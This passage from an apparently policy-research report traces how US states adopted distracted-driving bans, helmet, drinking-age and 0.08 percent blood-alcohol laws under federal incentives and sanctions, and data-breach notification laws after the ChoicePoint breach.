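In 2019 Ferdinand and colleagues studied emergency-department visits after crashes in 16 states from 2007 to 2014. Visits were 4 percent lower in states with a texting ban, or about 1,600 fewer a year. Under primary bans on all drivers the reduction was 8 percent, according to Sumners (2019) in *Laws against texting while driving save lives*. This time secondary bans also appeared to work. But Reagan (2021) pointed out in *Review of recent literature on the effectiveness of distracted driving laws* that the study had a single comparison state, Arizona, and that its model attributed an impossible 3,000 percent decrease in visits to speed limits below 70 miles per hour.

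### Broad bans and narrow ones

Most of these studies grouped laws by whether they mentioned texting. In *Bans on Cellphone Use While Driving and Traffic Fatalities*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2021) instead classified each state's law by how much phone use it prohibited, from calling only or texting only up to comprehensive bans on almost all hand-held use. Redelmeier, who had led the 1997 Toronto study, was a co-author. The study covered all 616,289 deaths in passenger-vehicle crashes in the fifty states from 1999 to 2016 and compared them by state and quarter.

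Driver deaths were 7 percent lower under comprehensive bans than under no ban, with a confidence interval of 3 to 10 percent. Leaving out the years before 2010 did not change the result, and it was almost the same for bans in their first year and bans more than two years old. Texting-only bans and calling-only bans made no detectable difference.

| Study | Outcome | Texting bans | Hand-held bans |
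|---|---|---|---|
| HLDI, 4 states | Collision claims | Up 1 to 9% | No change (a 2009 study) |
| Abouk and Adams, 2007–2010 | Deaths in single-vehicle crashes | Down 8% for a few months (primary) | Not separately estimated |
| Ferdinand and colleagues, 2000–2010 | All traffic deaths | Down 3% (primary) | Down 2%, not significant |
| Ferdinand's 2019 study, 2007–2014 | Emergency visits | Down 4% | Down about 5% |
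| Zhu and colleagues, 1999–2016 | Driver deaths | No change | Down 7% (comprehensive bans only) |

The study by Zhu and colleagues is the best of the group, but its weak point is that deaths of people other than drivers did not fall under comprehensive bans. The researchers argued that a law aimed at drivers affects driver deaths more directly, while deaths of motorcyclists and pedestrians depend on many other things. Still, a driver who pays more attention should also protect passengers. In *New Study Finds Hands-free Cellphone Laws Associated with Fewer Driver Deaths* (2021), Nationwide Children's Hospital, the lead author's institution, said that the laws prevent about 140 driver deaths and 13,900 driver injuries a year. The injury figure must be an extrapolation, since the study counted only deaths.

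Reagan's review gives a similar estimate for hand-held bans. It covered 16 studies published from 2015 to 2020. Nine used the national database of fatal crashes, and Reagan judged that only five of those had adequate methods. Four of the five estimated the effect of hand-held bans with primary enforcement, and on average they found a 12 percent reduction in fatal crash measures. One of the four reported a 25 percent reduction, which Reagan considered too large to believe. Without it the average is 8 percent, close to the result from Zhu and colleagues. Reagan cautioned that none of the five studies compared drivers affected by a ban with unaffected drivers in the same state, so they can't establish that the laws caused the reduction.

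### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that "primary" and "secondary" describe what police may do, so a state with a primary ban may still issue hardly any tickets. Zhu and colleagues had no data on citations, which they named as a limitation. In their results, comprehensive bans did almost as well without full primary enforcement (5 percent fewer driver deaths) as with it (7 percent), though few deaths fell into the group without it. So the advantage of primary enforcement, which the 2013 and 2014 studies support, is less certain for comprehensive bans.

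An experiment tested enforcement in Hartford, Connecticut, and Syracuse, New York, where police ran four publicized waves of ticketing between April 2010 and April 2011. The share of drivers holding a phone to the ear fell by 57 percent in Hartford and 15 percent in the Connecticut comparison cities. It fell by 32 percent in Syracuse, but by 40 percent in Albany, which had no campaign. Texting and other handling of phones fell sharply in both program cities and only slightly in the comparison cities. But IIHS reported that HLDI found no matching reduction in collision claims. Drivers may have replaced the phone with another distraction, or with hands-free calls.

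Researchers also disagree because of the outcomes they measure. If phones cause only a small share of crashes, even a successful ban will barely reduce the total. In 2010 IIHS and the National Safety Council, a nonprofit safety group, put phones' share at about a quarter of all crashes. California police attributed less than 1 percent to phones in their records, according to NHTSA, the federal highway safety agency. A ban that prevented a fifth of phone-related crashes would reduce all crashes by 5 percent under the first figure, which a study could detect, but by less than 0.2 percent under the second, which it could not.

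Counting only the crashes that police attribute to phones avoids this dilution but introduces the errors in police reports. A California study that did this found 66 percent fewer crashes attributed to hand-held phones after the state's 2008 ban. But the ban gave drivers a new reason to lie to police, and the study had no comparison state. In New Jersey, phone-related crashes went up after a ban while total crashes went down.

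Among other changes, the recession of 2008 and 2009 reduced driving just as the first large group of texting bans took effect, and texting was still growing quickly. Comparing states removes these influences only if they affected all the states equally. The HLDI study compared four states with their neighbors over a few months, so a local difference in the economy or the weather could easily have skewed its results.

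HLDI's president, Adrian Lund, had another explanation for the increases. He thought drivers had responded to the bans, probably by lowering their phones out of sight, which would take their eyes further from the road and for longer. If drivers had ignored the bans, he argued, crash rates should not have changed. In a driving simulator at the University of Glasgow, participants were much less likely to crash with a display at eye level than with one they had to look down at. The National Safety Council said it was speculative to suggest that bans had caused more crashes. Lund's explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have observed drivers hiding their phones more often after a ban, and the increases may have had nothing to do with texting.

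### From texting-only bans to hands-free laws

Texting-only bans were hard for police to enforce because texting looks much like dialing. In a comparison of 14 states cited by Zhu and colleagues, police issued 2,022 citations per 100,000 people a year where the law covered both calling and texting, and 14 per 100,000 where it covered only texting. Part of the gap is because more drivers call than text, but it is too large for that to be the only reason.

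Phones also changed, so a law against sending text messages may not cover a driver who is scrolling through social media. In KJZZ's *Arizonans are making fewer handheld calls while driving* (2026), Ian Reagan of IIHS described the state laws as a "hodgepodge" that had followed the technology, covering first calls and then texts. Laws against holding a phone at all do not have to list each activity. Hawaii's, for example, defines using a device as holding it while operating a vehicle.

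Starting in about 2018, when Georgia's hands-free law took effect, many states replaced their texting bans with similar laws. The research probably did little to start this change. Abouk had recommended universal bans with primary enforcement in 2013, and 18 states already had comprehensive bans by January 2020, more than a year before Zhu and colleagues published. Complaints about enforcement are a likelier cause, although the evidence for this comes mostly from interviews with police and sponsors' arguments.

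Some states were slow to replace their texting bans with hands-free laws. Washington State banned texting while driving in 2007 and passed a broad hands-free law in 2017. Minnesota took eleven years to make the same change, from 2008 to 2019, and Michigan took thirteen, from 2010 to 2023. Arizona had no statewide ban before 2019, when it went straight to a hands-free law. States that banned texting early therefore did not always get a law that police could enforce much sooner than states that acted late.

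The wording of a broad law can also affect how well it works. A 2022 IIHS study linked broad bans to fewer rear-end crashes in Oregon and Washington but not in California. Streetsblog San Francisco's *California's Laws on Cell Phone Use While Driving Are Not Good Enough* (2022) reports that the researchers thought California's wording was harder to understand and enforce.

### The hands-free exemption

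Like the earlier hand-held bans, these laws still allow hands-free calls, which the 1997 Toronto study found no safer than hand-held ones. Jennifer Ibrahim and colleagues criticized this kind of mismatch in 2011, concluding in *State Laws Restricting Driver Use of Mobile Communications Devices* that state policy was diverging from the evidence on risk. By then, 39 states and the District of Columbia restricted drivers' use of devices in some way.

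NHTSA still concludes that hands-free phones offer little or no safety advantage, but newer research it describes makes the hands-free exemption easier to defend. In a large study that recorded people's everyday driving, talking on a phone doubled the odds of a crash, while texting multiplied them by six and dialing by twelve. If those figures are right, banning handheld use addresses the worst of the danger. The exemption also avoids an enforcement problem. Roadside observers can recognize a hands-free call only if they see an earpiece or headset, and police officers would have the same difficulty, so a total ban would probably be hard to enforce, as texting bans were.

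### Arizona and Iowa

Arizona offers the most detailed test of whether a hands-free law keeps drivers from handling their phones. The state passed its law in April 2019, but police could issue only warnings until January 2021. IIHS's *Arizona's 'no holding' law cuts handheld calls but not other phone use* (2025) compared Arizona with Nevada, which had banned hand-held calls and texting since 2012 but did not ban holding a phone. The study used roadside observers and telematics data, which insurers' safe-driving apps collect from phone sensors.

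By 2024, Arizona drivers were spending 26 percent less time on hand-held calls. Typing, scrolling and swiping barely changed; according to the Arizona State Law Journal, the chance that a driver did any of these on a trip rose about 3 percent. Roadside observers recorded a 7 percent drop in hand-held calls, which was not statistically significant. State police issued a third fewer citations in 2024 than in 2021.

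*Evaluation of Arizona's statewide handheld cellphone ban* (Reagan and Cicchino, 2026) may understate what the law achieved. Its "before" period ran from April 2019 to December 2020, when holding a phone while driving was already illegal, so the comparison shows the effect of adding fines and misses any change that came with the law itself. The pandemic also fell in the middle of the study, and the telematics data cover only drivers who agreed to let an insurer track them. IIHS depends on insurers' money, but it reported a largely disappointing result here.

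Figures from companies are more favorable. Cambridge Mobile Telematics' *Distracted Driving Down in First Year of Iowa's Hands-Free Law* (2026) reported that phone handling in Iowa fell by 6.9 percent and hand-held call time by 6.2 percent between July 2025 and May 2026. It claimed that this helped prevent about 470 crashes and three deaths, but Carscoops (2026) pointed out that the study relied on modeled estimates instead of verified crash reductions. Iowa police could only give warnings until January 1, 2026, so the study covers just five months in which drivers could be fined. Nationwide's *New data shows reduction in distracted driving* reported larger drops among the insurer's own customers, including 13.6 percent less screen-tapping. Both Nationwide and Cambridge Mobile Telematics, which supplies phone-tracking data to insurers, have a commercial interest in the apps that produced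 the data.

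## Drunk-driving and motorcycle-helmet laws under federal pressure

The states banned texting while driving without any federal money behind the bans. For other road hazards, Congress used highway funds to press states to pass laws, through either incentives or sanctions. States often passed laws very quickly under a sanction, while incentives had much less effect. In one case, after Congress lifted the penalty, states dropped the laws almost as quickly as they had adopted them.

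### Motorcycle helmets

In 1941 the British neurosurgeon Hugh Cairns published a study of head injuries among army motorcyclists and argued for crash helmets. No US state had a helmet law in 1965, according to CDC's *MV PICCS Intervention*, a guide to road-safety measures. Counting from 1941 as the year the hazard was recognized, the first state law took about 25 years.

The Highway Safety Act of 1966 let the Secretary of Transportation set safety standards for the states, and a standard issued in 1967 required helmets for all riders. A state that ignored it risked losing federal safety money and 10 percent of its highway construction funds. Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer (2000), in *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal in Arkansas and Texas*, count 22 states with such laws by the end of 1967 and 14 more soon afterward. The twenty-fifth state therefore acted only a year or two after the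 first, an even shorter gap than for texting bans. By July 1975 the total was 47.

Some states did not comply with the condition. Michigan repealed its law in 1968 and later reinstated it, according to Claims Journal's *State by State Look at Motorcycle and Bicycle Helmet Use Laws* (2013). California, Illinois and Utah still had no full helmet law in 1975. When the Department of Transportation moved to penalize states without one, the states lobbied Congress, which responded in 1976 by taking away the Secretary's power to require helmet laws. Congress also ended the power to withhold the 10 percent for breach of any other standard under the act, as Livingston, an NHTSA official, later recounted.

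Between 1975 and 1979, the number of states with full helmet laws fell from 47 to about 20, as 27 states repealed their laws or limited them to riders under 18. Motorcycle deaths rose 46 percent, from 3,312 in 1976 to 4,850 in 1979. These counts aren't adjusted for any growth in riding, so they don't show how many of the added deaths the repeals caused.

Congress tried again in 1991 with a milder penalty, which moved some of a state's construction money into safety programs. It repealed that penalty in 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *Motorcycle Safety* (2008) reports that the number of full helmet laws fell after each of the two repeals. Texas and Arkansas, for example, weakened theirs in 1997. In 2024, 17 states still required helmets for all riders. Carrier Management (2024) notes that most states weakened their helmet laws while seat-belt laws were getting stricter.

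Helmet laws may have been unusually vulnerable to repeal. A helmet mainly protects the person wearing it, so opponents could argue that the law interfered with a risk riders chose for themselves. Riders also organized against it. A drunk driver endangers other people too, and few voters would join a group to defend drunk driving. The helmet-law repeals therefore do not prove that every law passed under federal pressure would be repealed without it.

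### Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the drinking age

Drunk driving was also a long-recognized danger. An American medical journal linked fatal crashes to drivers' drinking in 1904, and New York made drunk driving a crime in 1910, a first-law lag of six years. In 1939 Indiana became the first state to presume that drivers were impaired if their blood alcohol was above a fixed level, according to *CDC Grand Rounds*, a review of injury prevention. The level was 0.15 percent, almost twice today's usual limit. In the 1960s, as research on crash risk accumulated, states began lowering their limits to 0.10 percent.

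Public views of drunk driving changed around 1980. That May, a driver with previous drunk-driving convictions killed 13-year-old Cari Lightner in California, and her mother, Candy Lightner, founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD). Prosecutors, judges and jurors had often treated drunk driving as a lapse that any drinker might commit, and the deaths as accidents. MADD presented it as a violent crime with victims, and parents told legislators about particular children. The group also pointed to lenient sentences and repeat offenders, so legislators could be blamed for failing to address a familiar risk.

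In their work with legislatures, MADD staff tracked research, compiled state laws, ran workshops, testified at hearings and published report cards that graded the states. The report cards let lawmakers compare their state with its neighbors, which may have strengthened the influence of neighboring states. By NHTSA's count, states passed more than 2,000 laws against alcohol-impaired driving between 1982 and the mid-1990s.

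MADD was an important force behind many of those laws, but nobody can say how many would have passed without it. President Reagan appointed a commission on drunk driving in 1982, other victims' groups were active, and national figures on alcohol in fatal crashes were improving. MADD differed most clearly in scale from the families who later campaigned for phone bans. They mostly worked on one legislature at a time, while MADD was soon large enough to lobby Congress.

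Its biggest success there concerned the drinking age. Nearly all states had set it at 21 after Prohibition. Between 1970 and 1975, 29 of them lowered it to 18, 19 or 20, largely because the voting age had fallen, according to the FTC, the federal consumer agency. Some states then raised it again, but in 1984 it still ranged from 18 to 21, and 23 states had it at 21 for all alcohol. Teenagers could drive across a state border to drink, so supporters of a national rule had a good argument that one state's law affected another state's roads.

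Reagan at first opposed a federal penalty as an intrusion on the states, but he changed his mind and signed the National Minimum Drinking Age Act in July 1984. A state that let people under 21 buy alcohol or possess it in public stood to lose 5 percent of its federal highway construction funds in fiscal 1987 and 10 percent after that, according to *The National Minimum Drinking Age Act*, a page by the National Youth Rights Association, which opposes the law. Broward College reports that every state had a drinking age of 21 by 1988. The 27 states that still had lower drinking ages when the act was signed took four years to raise them, including two before any money was at risk.

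### South Dakota v. Dole

South Dakota, which allowed 19-year-olds to buy weak beer, sued. It argued that the Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition, left alcohol regulation to the states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled against the state, seven to two. The majority held that Congress could attach the condition to highway money because South Dakota was free to refuse. It did not decide whether Congress could set a drinking age directly.

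The Court listed limits on such conditions. The spending must serve the general welfare, Congress must state the condition clearly, the condition must relate to the purpose of the money, and it must not require a state to violate the Constitution. The Court added that an offer could be so coercive that it became compulsion, but thought a loss of 5 percent of highway funds was nowhere near that point.

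Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented because she thought the drinking age had too little to do with building highways. She reasoned that the law stopped 19-year-olds from drinking even when they had no intention of driving, and did nothing about older drunk drivers. Her objection is relevant again now that the federal government has threatened to withhold money from states over their AI laws.

The Court first found a spending condition too coercive in 2012, when it ruled on the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Congress had threatened to withhold all Medicaid funds from states that refused to expand the program. Those funds made up more than 10 percent of the average state's budget, whereas South Dakota had faced a loss of less than half of 1 percent of its budget. The law gives little guidance on losses between those two figures, so Congress has considerable room to design a sanction, provided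 that the money and the condition are related.

### From bonuses to a sanction for the 0.08 percent limit

The best comparison of incentives and sanctions comes from the 0.08 percent blood alcohol limit. Utah was the first state to adopt it, in 1980 according to *CDC Grand Rounds* and in 1983 according to other histories. NHTSA recommended the limit to all states in 1992, and about fifteen had adopted it by 1998.

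Congressional supporters of a 0.08 percent blood-alcohol limit wanted from the start to penalize states that did not adopt it. The Congressional Research Service's *Drunk Driving* describes bills introduced in 1997 that would have withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from those states in the first year and 10 percent later. Congress instead chose bonuses, and a 1998 transportation act set aside $500 million over six years for states with a 0.08 percent law, with annual funding rising from $55 million in 1998 to $110 million in 2003.

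Soon after the program began, 17 states qualified, so the $55 million came to about $3 million each. By October 2000, when Congress turned to a sanction, no more than 19 states had the law. Four more states had passed it in over two years, a pace no faster than in the mid-1990s, when there was no bonus.

According to NHTSA's *0.08 BAC Sanction* (2001), a state without a 0.08 percent blood alcohol limit by fiscal 2004 would lose 2 percent of its highway construction money that year. The penalty would grow by two points a year to 8 percent, and a state that passed the law within four years would get the withheld money back. An American fact sheet catalogued by SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, lists 45 states with the law at about the time the withholding began. The last state passed its law in 2004.

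Suppose a state receives $400 million a year in the affected highway funds. Without the law it would lose $8 million in the first year and $32 million in the fourth, for a total of $80 million over four years. The bonus would have brought it a few million dollars a year. The sanction also had a deadline. Highway contractors and governors who would never have lobbied for a few million in safety grants had a reason to care about a cut in construction money.

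Two other factors complicate the comparison. The bonuses continued until 2003, so states that acted after 2000 could collect a bonus and also avoid the penalty, and the legislatures still undecided in 2000 had already been debating the limit for years. But roughly 26 states adopted the limit in three years, after about 19 in the previous two decades, and these factors are unlikely to account for most of so large a jump.

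The twenty-fifth state acted in 2001, so the half-adoption time measured from Utah's law was 18 or 21 years, nearly as long as for the hand-held phone ban. The next twenty states took only two or three years. The half-adoption time for this law therefore mostly reflects how long Congress took to threaten a penalty.

Safety research had been available throughout. A 1991 NHTSA study of California's 0.08 percent law found that 81 percent of the state's drivers knew the limit had become stricter. Federal Register (2003), the notice of the rule that put the sanction into effect, cites an estimate that about 590 lives a year could be saved if every state adopted the limit. Such evidence probably helped persuade Congress, but it did not lead most state legislatures to act during the 1990s.

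Two other drunk-driving laws suggest that the form of the penalty matters. In 1995, in the same act that removed the helmet penalty, Congress threatened to withhold highway funds from states that did not set a near-zero alcohol limit for drivers under 21. All states had such a law by 1998. That year, Congress tried a weaker penalty for states that allowed open containers of alcohol in cars, requiring them to spend part of their construction funds on safety but not taking any money away. Griffin (2021) reports that 40 states had laws that met the federal standard 23 years later. A penalty that only redirects money restricts how a state's highway department can spend it, but does not reduce the state's total funds.

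### The distracted-driving grants

In 2012 Congress chose a small financial incentive to encourage states to pass laws on phone use by drivers. Automotive Fleet reported that states with qualifying laws would share $17.5 million in fiscal 2013. That is less than a third of the first year's bonuses for the 0.08 percent blood alcohol limit.

The conditions were also strict. A state had to ban drivers from reading or entering data on a phone, which is broader than a ban on writing messages, and ban drivers under 18 or on a learner's or intermediate license from using a phone at all. Both laws had to allow primary enforcement and carry a fine of at least $25. Most states had some kind of texting ban, but a state whose laws missed any of these conditions received no money.

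The table gives results from NHTSA's *FY 2019 Grant Funding Table*, *FY 2020 Grant Funding Table* and *FY 2021 Grant Funding Table*. The counts cover 56 governments, including the District of Columbia and the territories.

| Fiscal year | Applied | Won | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 17 | 4 | Connecticut, Maine, New Jersey, Oregon |
| 2020 | 17 | 7 | The same four, with Arkansas, Rhode Island and Vermont |
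| 2021 | 11 | 8 | The same seven, with West Virginia |

Nine of the thirteen applicants that failed in 2019 fell short on at least two conditions. Georgia, which had passed a broad hands-free law the year before, was among the states turned down. Louisiana and Ohio failed all four conditions in each of the three years. The conditions cannot be reliably ranked by how often states failed them, because NHTSA stopped checking an application once it found an unmet mandatory requirement, and it warned that its lists of failures were incomplete.

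Rhode Island and West Virginia came close to qualifying in 2019, with a single recorded failure each, and later qualified. California, Hawaii, Illinois, Indiana, Utah and Washington applied unsuccessfully in 2019 and 2020 and did not apply in 2021. The chance of a share in a small fund was apparently not enough to make them rewrite their laws.

The spread of texting bans shows no sign of an effect from the grants either. In 2011, bans took effect in 4 of the 20 states that had none. In 2012 and 2013 together, they took effect in 7 of the other 16, or about a quarter of the remaining states each year. The two rates are too close, and the numbers too small, to show an effect. The grants never required a hand-held ban for all drivers, so they could have encouraged those laws only indirectly.

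Congress later loosened the rules. A 2015 transportation act gave states more flexibility to qualify for some safety grants, according to NHTSA's *Uniform Procedures for State Highway Safety Grant Programs* (2016). It also created a temporary "special" distracted-driving grant, listed in NHTSA's *FY 2018 Grant Funding Table*, for states whose texting bans did not meet the full conditions. The infrastructure law of November 2021 amended the program again and significantly increased highway safety grant funding, according to Federal Register (2023).

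Strict conditions undermined grants for graduated licensing as well as for phone laws. Graduated licensing gives new drivers full privileges in stages, and Congress offered money for it in the same three years. Four governments applied in 2019, three in 2020 and one in 2021, and none won.

### Incentives and sanctions side by side

| Federal measure | Money at stake | States with the law before | States with the law after |
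|---|---|---|---|
| Helmet condition, 1966–67 | 10% of highway construction funds, plus safety funds | 0 | 36 within about two years, 47 by 1975; about 20 by 1979, after the repeal |
| Drinking-age sanction, 1984 | 5%, then 10% | 23 | 50 by 1988 |
| 0.08% bonuses, 1998 | Shares of $500 million over six years | About 15 | No more than 19 by October 2000 |
| 0.08% sanction, 2000 | 2%, rising to 8% | No more than 19 | 45 at about the 2003 deadline, all by 2004 |
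| Open-container penalty, 1998 | Part of construction funds moved to safety | Not comparable | 40 by 2021 |
| Distracted-driving grants, 2012 | $17.5 million for all states in the first year | Over 30 texting bans, many of them too weak to qualify | 8 qualifying in 2021 |

Sanctions that took away construction money got nearly every state to comply in three to nine years. Grants and bonuses persuaded far fewer states, but both were small, so this doesn't show that incentives can't work. A bonus as large as the threatened cut might have done as well, but it would have cost the federal government a great deal, whereas a successful sanction costs almost nothing because the states comply and keep their money.

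Federal pressure can get reluctant states to act much sooner, but it doesn't reliably produce early action on a new hazard, because Congress has to pass the sanction first. Congress passed the sanction for the 0.08 percent limit eight years after NHTSA recommended that limit, and the last state took another four years to act. States that oppose a sanction can also use their senators to get it repealed, as happened with the helmet sanction.

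### Deaths, young drivers and neighbors

Federal money explains the late stage of adoption better than the early one, when states were acting by choice. Macinko and Silver (2015), in *Diffusion of impaired driving laws among US states*, studied what made states act, using event history models for the years 1980 to 2010. They chose seven laws:

- a 0.08 percent blood alcohol limit
- a ban on open containers of alcohol in cars
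- a near-zero limit for drivers under 21
- license suspension for impaired driving
- minimum fines
- mandatory community service
- minimum prison terms

The models included each state's politics, the professionalism of its legislature, its government's resources, its earlier laws, unemployment, alcohol consumption and the traffic death rate. They also included the laws of neighboring states and changes in federal law as outside influences. One part of the analysis covered first-time adoption, and another used pairs of states to study the adoptions that followed.

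The number of impaired-driving laws rose strongly over the period. The two strongest predictors of a state's first adoption were the share of young people in its population and a neighbor with a similar law. The state's overall traffic death rate did not predict adoption, as Silver explained in Claims Journal's *Driver Age and Neighboring States Best Predictor of Drunk Driving Law Adoption*. Neither did the governor's party or divided control of the legislature. Neighbors' laws and the state's own record of passing such laws predicted later adoptions, but the share of young people no longer did. States with other alcohol laws were less likely to adopt a first impaired-driving law, and Macinko and Silver suggested that legislators treated one kind of law as a substitute for another.

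Only two of the seven laws, the 0.08 percent limit and the near-zero limit for young drivers, passed in every state, and both were backed by federal sanctions.

States with high road death rates did not pass these laws sooner, which counts against the common belief that legislatures act when injury figures get bad enough. So does the spread of texting bans before good crash data was available. But the study could have missed a real influence of injury data.

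Macinko and Silver tested whether the states with more drunk-driving deaths acted first, but data on deaths can influence legislatures even if those states did not. National figures are the most important example. If a national report on drunk-driving deaths alarms all fifty legislatures in the same year, it raises the chance of adoption everywhere at once. A model that compares states would count that rise as part of the general upward trend, and the states' own death rates would still not predict which states acted first.

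The overall traffic death rate was also a broad measure, since it includes sober drivers who die on icy or badly lit roads. Rural states tend to have high rates because people drive long distances at high speed and hospitals are far away, which has little to do with drinking. A Wyoming legislator could reasonably respond to a high death rate by considering better ambulance service before breath tests. Deaths in alcohol-related crashes would have been a better measure of the problem these laws address.

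An effective drunk-driving law reduces deaths, so a state that acts early may have a lower death rate by the time it considers its next law. *Preventing Impaired Driving Opportunities and Problems* describes an analysis that attributed 44 percent of the reduction in fatal crashes between 1982 and 2005 to five basic alcohol laws. An effect that large could make states with high death rates look slow to act in a simple comparison, even if deaths had prompted the first laws.

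Finally, the share of residents aged 15 to 24 is itself a measure of risk, because that group is the most likely to die or be injured in such crashes. Silver suggested that states may be more willing to regulate at first when the law protects young people. This fits MADD's campaign, which emphasized dead children, and the ease with which states restricted teenagers' phones. The variable may also reflect something else about states with many young people, such as college towns or a growing population.

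A different kind of study gives some support to the finding on neighbors, although adjoining states may simply resemble each other. Hwang and Berry (2019), in *Deterring Drunk Driving*, counted how many of sixteen drunk-driving laws each state had between 1990 and 2010. States that fell behind the national average moved toward it, which Hwang and Berry called a bandwagon effect. Some of this movement may have occurred because states with few laws had more left to pass. States with larger and more professional highway departments, and states that had been quick to adopt other traffic-safety laws, also had more of the sixteen. A general tendency to adopt new policies was not associated with having more of them.

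## Laws requiring notice of data breaches

A data breach occurs when an outsider gets personal information that a company or public agency keeps on its computers, such as Social Security or credit card numbers. Thieves can use the information to borrow or spend in the victims' names, a crime called identity theft. Unlike drunk driving, a breach kills nobody, and its victims may live in every state. The company usually learns of the breach before they do. In 2005 alone, 22 states passed laws requiring notice of breaches, although Congress never threatened to withhold money from states without one.

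### California's 2002 law

In April 2002 a hacker got into the computers of California's state payroll office, which held the names, Social Security numbers and salaries of more than 260,000 state employees. InformationWeek reported that the employees learned of the breach about two months later. The database also covered state legislators (Ober and Wiseman 2003). On September 25 the governor signed a breach notification law, which took effect on July 1, 2003.

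Joe Simitian, a new legislator who co-introduced the measure, later attributed its passage largely to luck. The causes he listed included "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures" (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*). The payroll breach gave lawmakers a personal reason to vote for the bill, but it doesn't fully explain why California acted first.

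The California Legislature's *SB 1386* (2002) covers state agencies and anyone who does business in California. If an unauthorized person has acquired computerized personal information, or probably has, the organization must tell every affected California resident without unreasonable delay. Personal information means a name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's license number, or a financial account number and the code needed to use it. Encrypted data is exempt, and police can ask for a delay. According to Perkins Coie's *Security Breach Notification Chart* (2008), an organization can use email, its website and the news media instead of individual letters if notice would cost more than $250,000 or go to more than 500,000 people.

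The law set no security standards, did not specify how many days companies had to notify victims, and did not require them to inform a regulator. The duty to notify depended on where the victim lived, so a company in any state had to comply if it did business in California and held Californians' data.

### The ChoicePoint breach

ChoicePoint, a data broker based in Georgia, sold personal records to businesses and government agencies that wanted to check people's backgrounds. Identity thieves gained access to the records of 145,000 people by setting up about 50 fictitious businesses. The company learned of the breach in October 2004, according to InformationWeek's *Law Requires ChoicePoint to Disclose Fraud*. In February 2005 it wrote to about 35,000 of the victims, all in California.

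*Treating Personal Data Too Casually*, in the Los Angeles Times, argued that the ChoicePoint data theft became public only because of California's law, and that the company had apparently meant to inform only Californians. The attorney general of Illinois and 18 others then pressed ChoicePoint to notify people in other states, and it agreed, according to Internet News' *ChoicePoint Data Theft Fallout Spreads to 145,000*.

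ChoicePoint told securities regulators that it had based its count of victims only on records the thieves accessed after July 1, 2003, the day California's law took effect, according to the ACLU's *The ChoicePoint ID Theft Case*. The company later raised its count to 163,000. In January 2006 it agreed to pay $10 million in penalties and $5 million to consumers to settle federal charges, according to *Data Security* (Stevens 2006), a report for Congress.

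### Thirty-two laws in two years

Days after the disclosure, Georgia legislators introduced a bill modeled on California's law. By early April 2005, 26 states were considering such bills, many at the urging of their attorneys general, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005). By mid-May, at least 34 states had bills and six had new laws, according to NCSL figures quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Breach Disclosure Laws* (2005). In the 41 states for which Romanosky and colleagues could find the dates, the median time from filing to the governor's signature was four months.

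The table shows when each state first passed a breach law. It follows the list of statutes in Hamilton (2025), a law-journal study, with a few dates corrected using Stevens and Perkins Coie. No state passed its first law in the years the table omits.

| Year | States without a law at the start | First laws passed | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2005 | 49 | 22 | 23 |
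| 2006 | 27 | 10 | 33 |
| 2007 | 17 | 5 | 38 |
| 2008 | 12 | 6 | 44 |
| 2009 | 6 | 1 | 45 |
| 2010 | 5 | 1 | 46 |
| 2014 | 4 | 1 | 47 |
| 2017 | 3 | 1 | 48 |
| 2018 | 2 | 2 | 50 |

Contact between states can't explain the jump in 2005. Gray's equation would need a b of about 22 to take the share of states with a law from 2 to 46 percent in one year, and Gray's highest estimate was 0.38. The same calculation gives 0.8 for 2006 and 0.4 for 2007. As with texting bans, the fall in b suggests a push that reached many states at once. The likely source is the ChoicePoint breach, which was a focusing event, meaning a sudden, widely reported incident that puts a problem on many legislatures' agendas together. Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015) reports that Pam Greenberg of NCSL also said the breach had spurred a number of the state laws.

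States kept passing notice laws after the first headlines about data breaches. Of the states still without a law at the start of each year, 45 percent passed one in 2005, 37 percent in 2006, 29 percent in 2007 and 50 percent in 2008.

| | Breach notification laws |
|---|---|
| Recognition date | 2002 (payroll breach), or 1998 |
| First state law | September 2002 (California) |
| First-law lag | Under 6 months, or 4 years |
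| Twenty-fifth state | Spring 2006 |
| Half-adoption time | About 3½ years |
| Forty-fifth state | 2009 (Missouri) |
| Time to forty-five states | About 7 years |
| Fiftieth state | March 2018 (Alabama) |
| Time to all fifty states | 15½ years |

The 1998 date is when Congress made identity theft a federal crime, which shows that officials already took the harm seriously, though not yet as a result of breaches. The date of the twenty-fifth law is more certain. Crowell & Moring's *To Notify or Not to Notify* (2006) counted 24 states with laws on April 7, 2006, and WilmerHale (2006) counted 30 at the beginning of May. Half the states took about as long to pass these laws as they took to pass texting bans, but more than two years of that time passed before any state followed California. The twenty-fifth law came only about 14 months after ChoicePoint's disclosure.

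Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi, New Mexico and South Dakota had no breach law at the end of 2009. Their residents probably received many notices anyway, since a company that had to write to customers in 45 states had little reason to leave out the other five. That would have reduced the pressure on their legislatures to pass a law. South Dakota and Alabama were the last states to enact one, on March 21 and 28, 2018, according to McDonald Hopkins' *50 out of 50*.

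### How a reporting duty produced the evidence

Before California's law took effect, a company that lost personal data could usually keep the loss secret, so nobody could count breaches. California was so large that most national companies had customers there. Once the companies had to write to those customers, reporters and officials elsewhere found out, and other states' attorneys general asked why their residents had received no letter. According to Bingisser, most later state laws were modeled on California's.

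Reports of many other breaches followed ChoicePoint's. Mierzwinski (2005) told a Senate committee that September that organizations had reported more than 75 breaches that year, affecting over 50 million Americans, and that the public would not have known of them without California's law. Stevens also attributed the disclosures largely to that law. As other states passed their own versions, more organizations had to report breaches, so the number of known breaches kept growing.

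Breach notification laws required organizations to report data thefts that often only they could detect. There was no comparable source of data on crashes involving phone use, which police could rarely identify. Like breach laws, some recent AI laws require developers to report incidents.

Romanosky and colleagues point out that the laws themselves increase the number of reported breaches, because companies that once kept quiet now have to disclose. Legislators therefore could not tell from a rising count whether the problem was getting worse. Some breaches also stayed hidden after the laws passed, and Bisogni, Asghari and Van Eeten describe their number as unknown.

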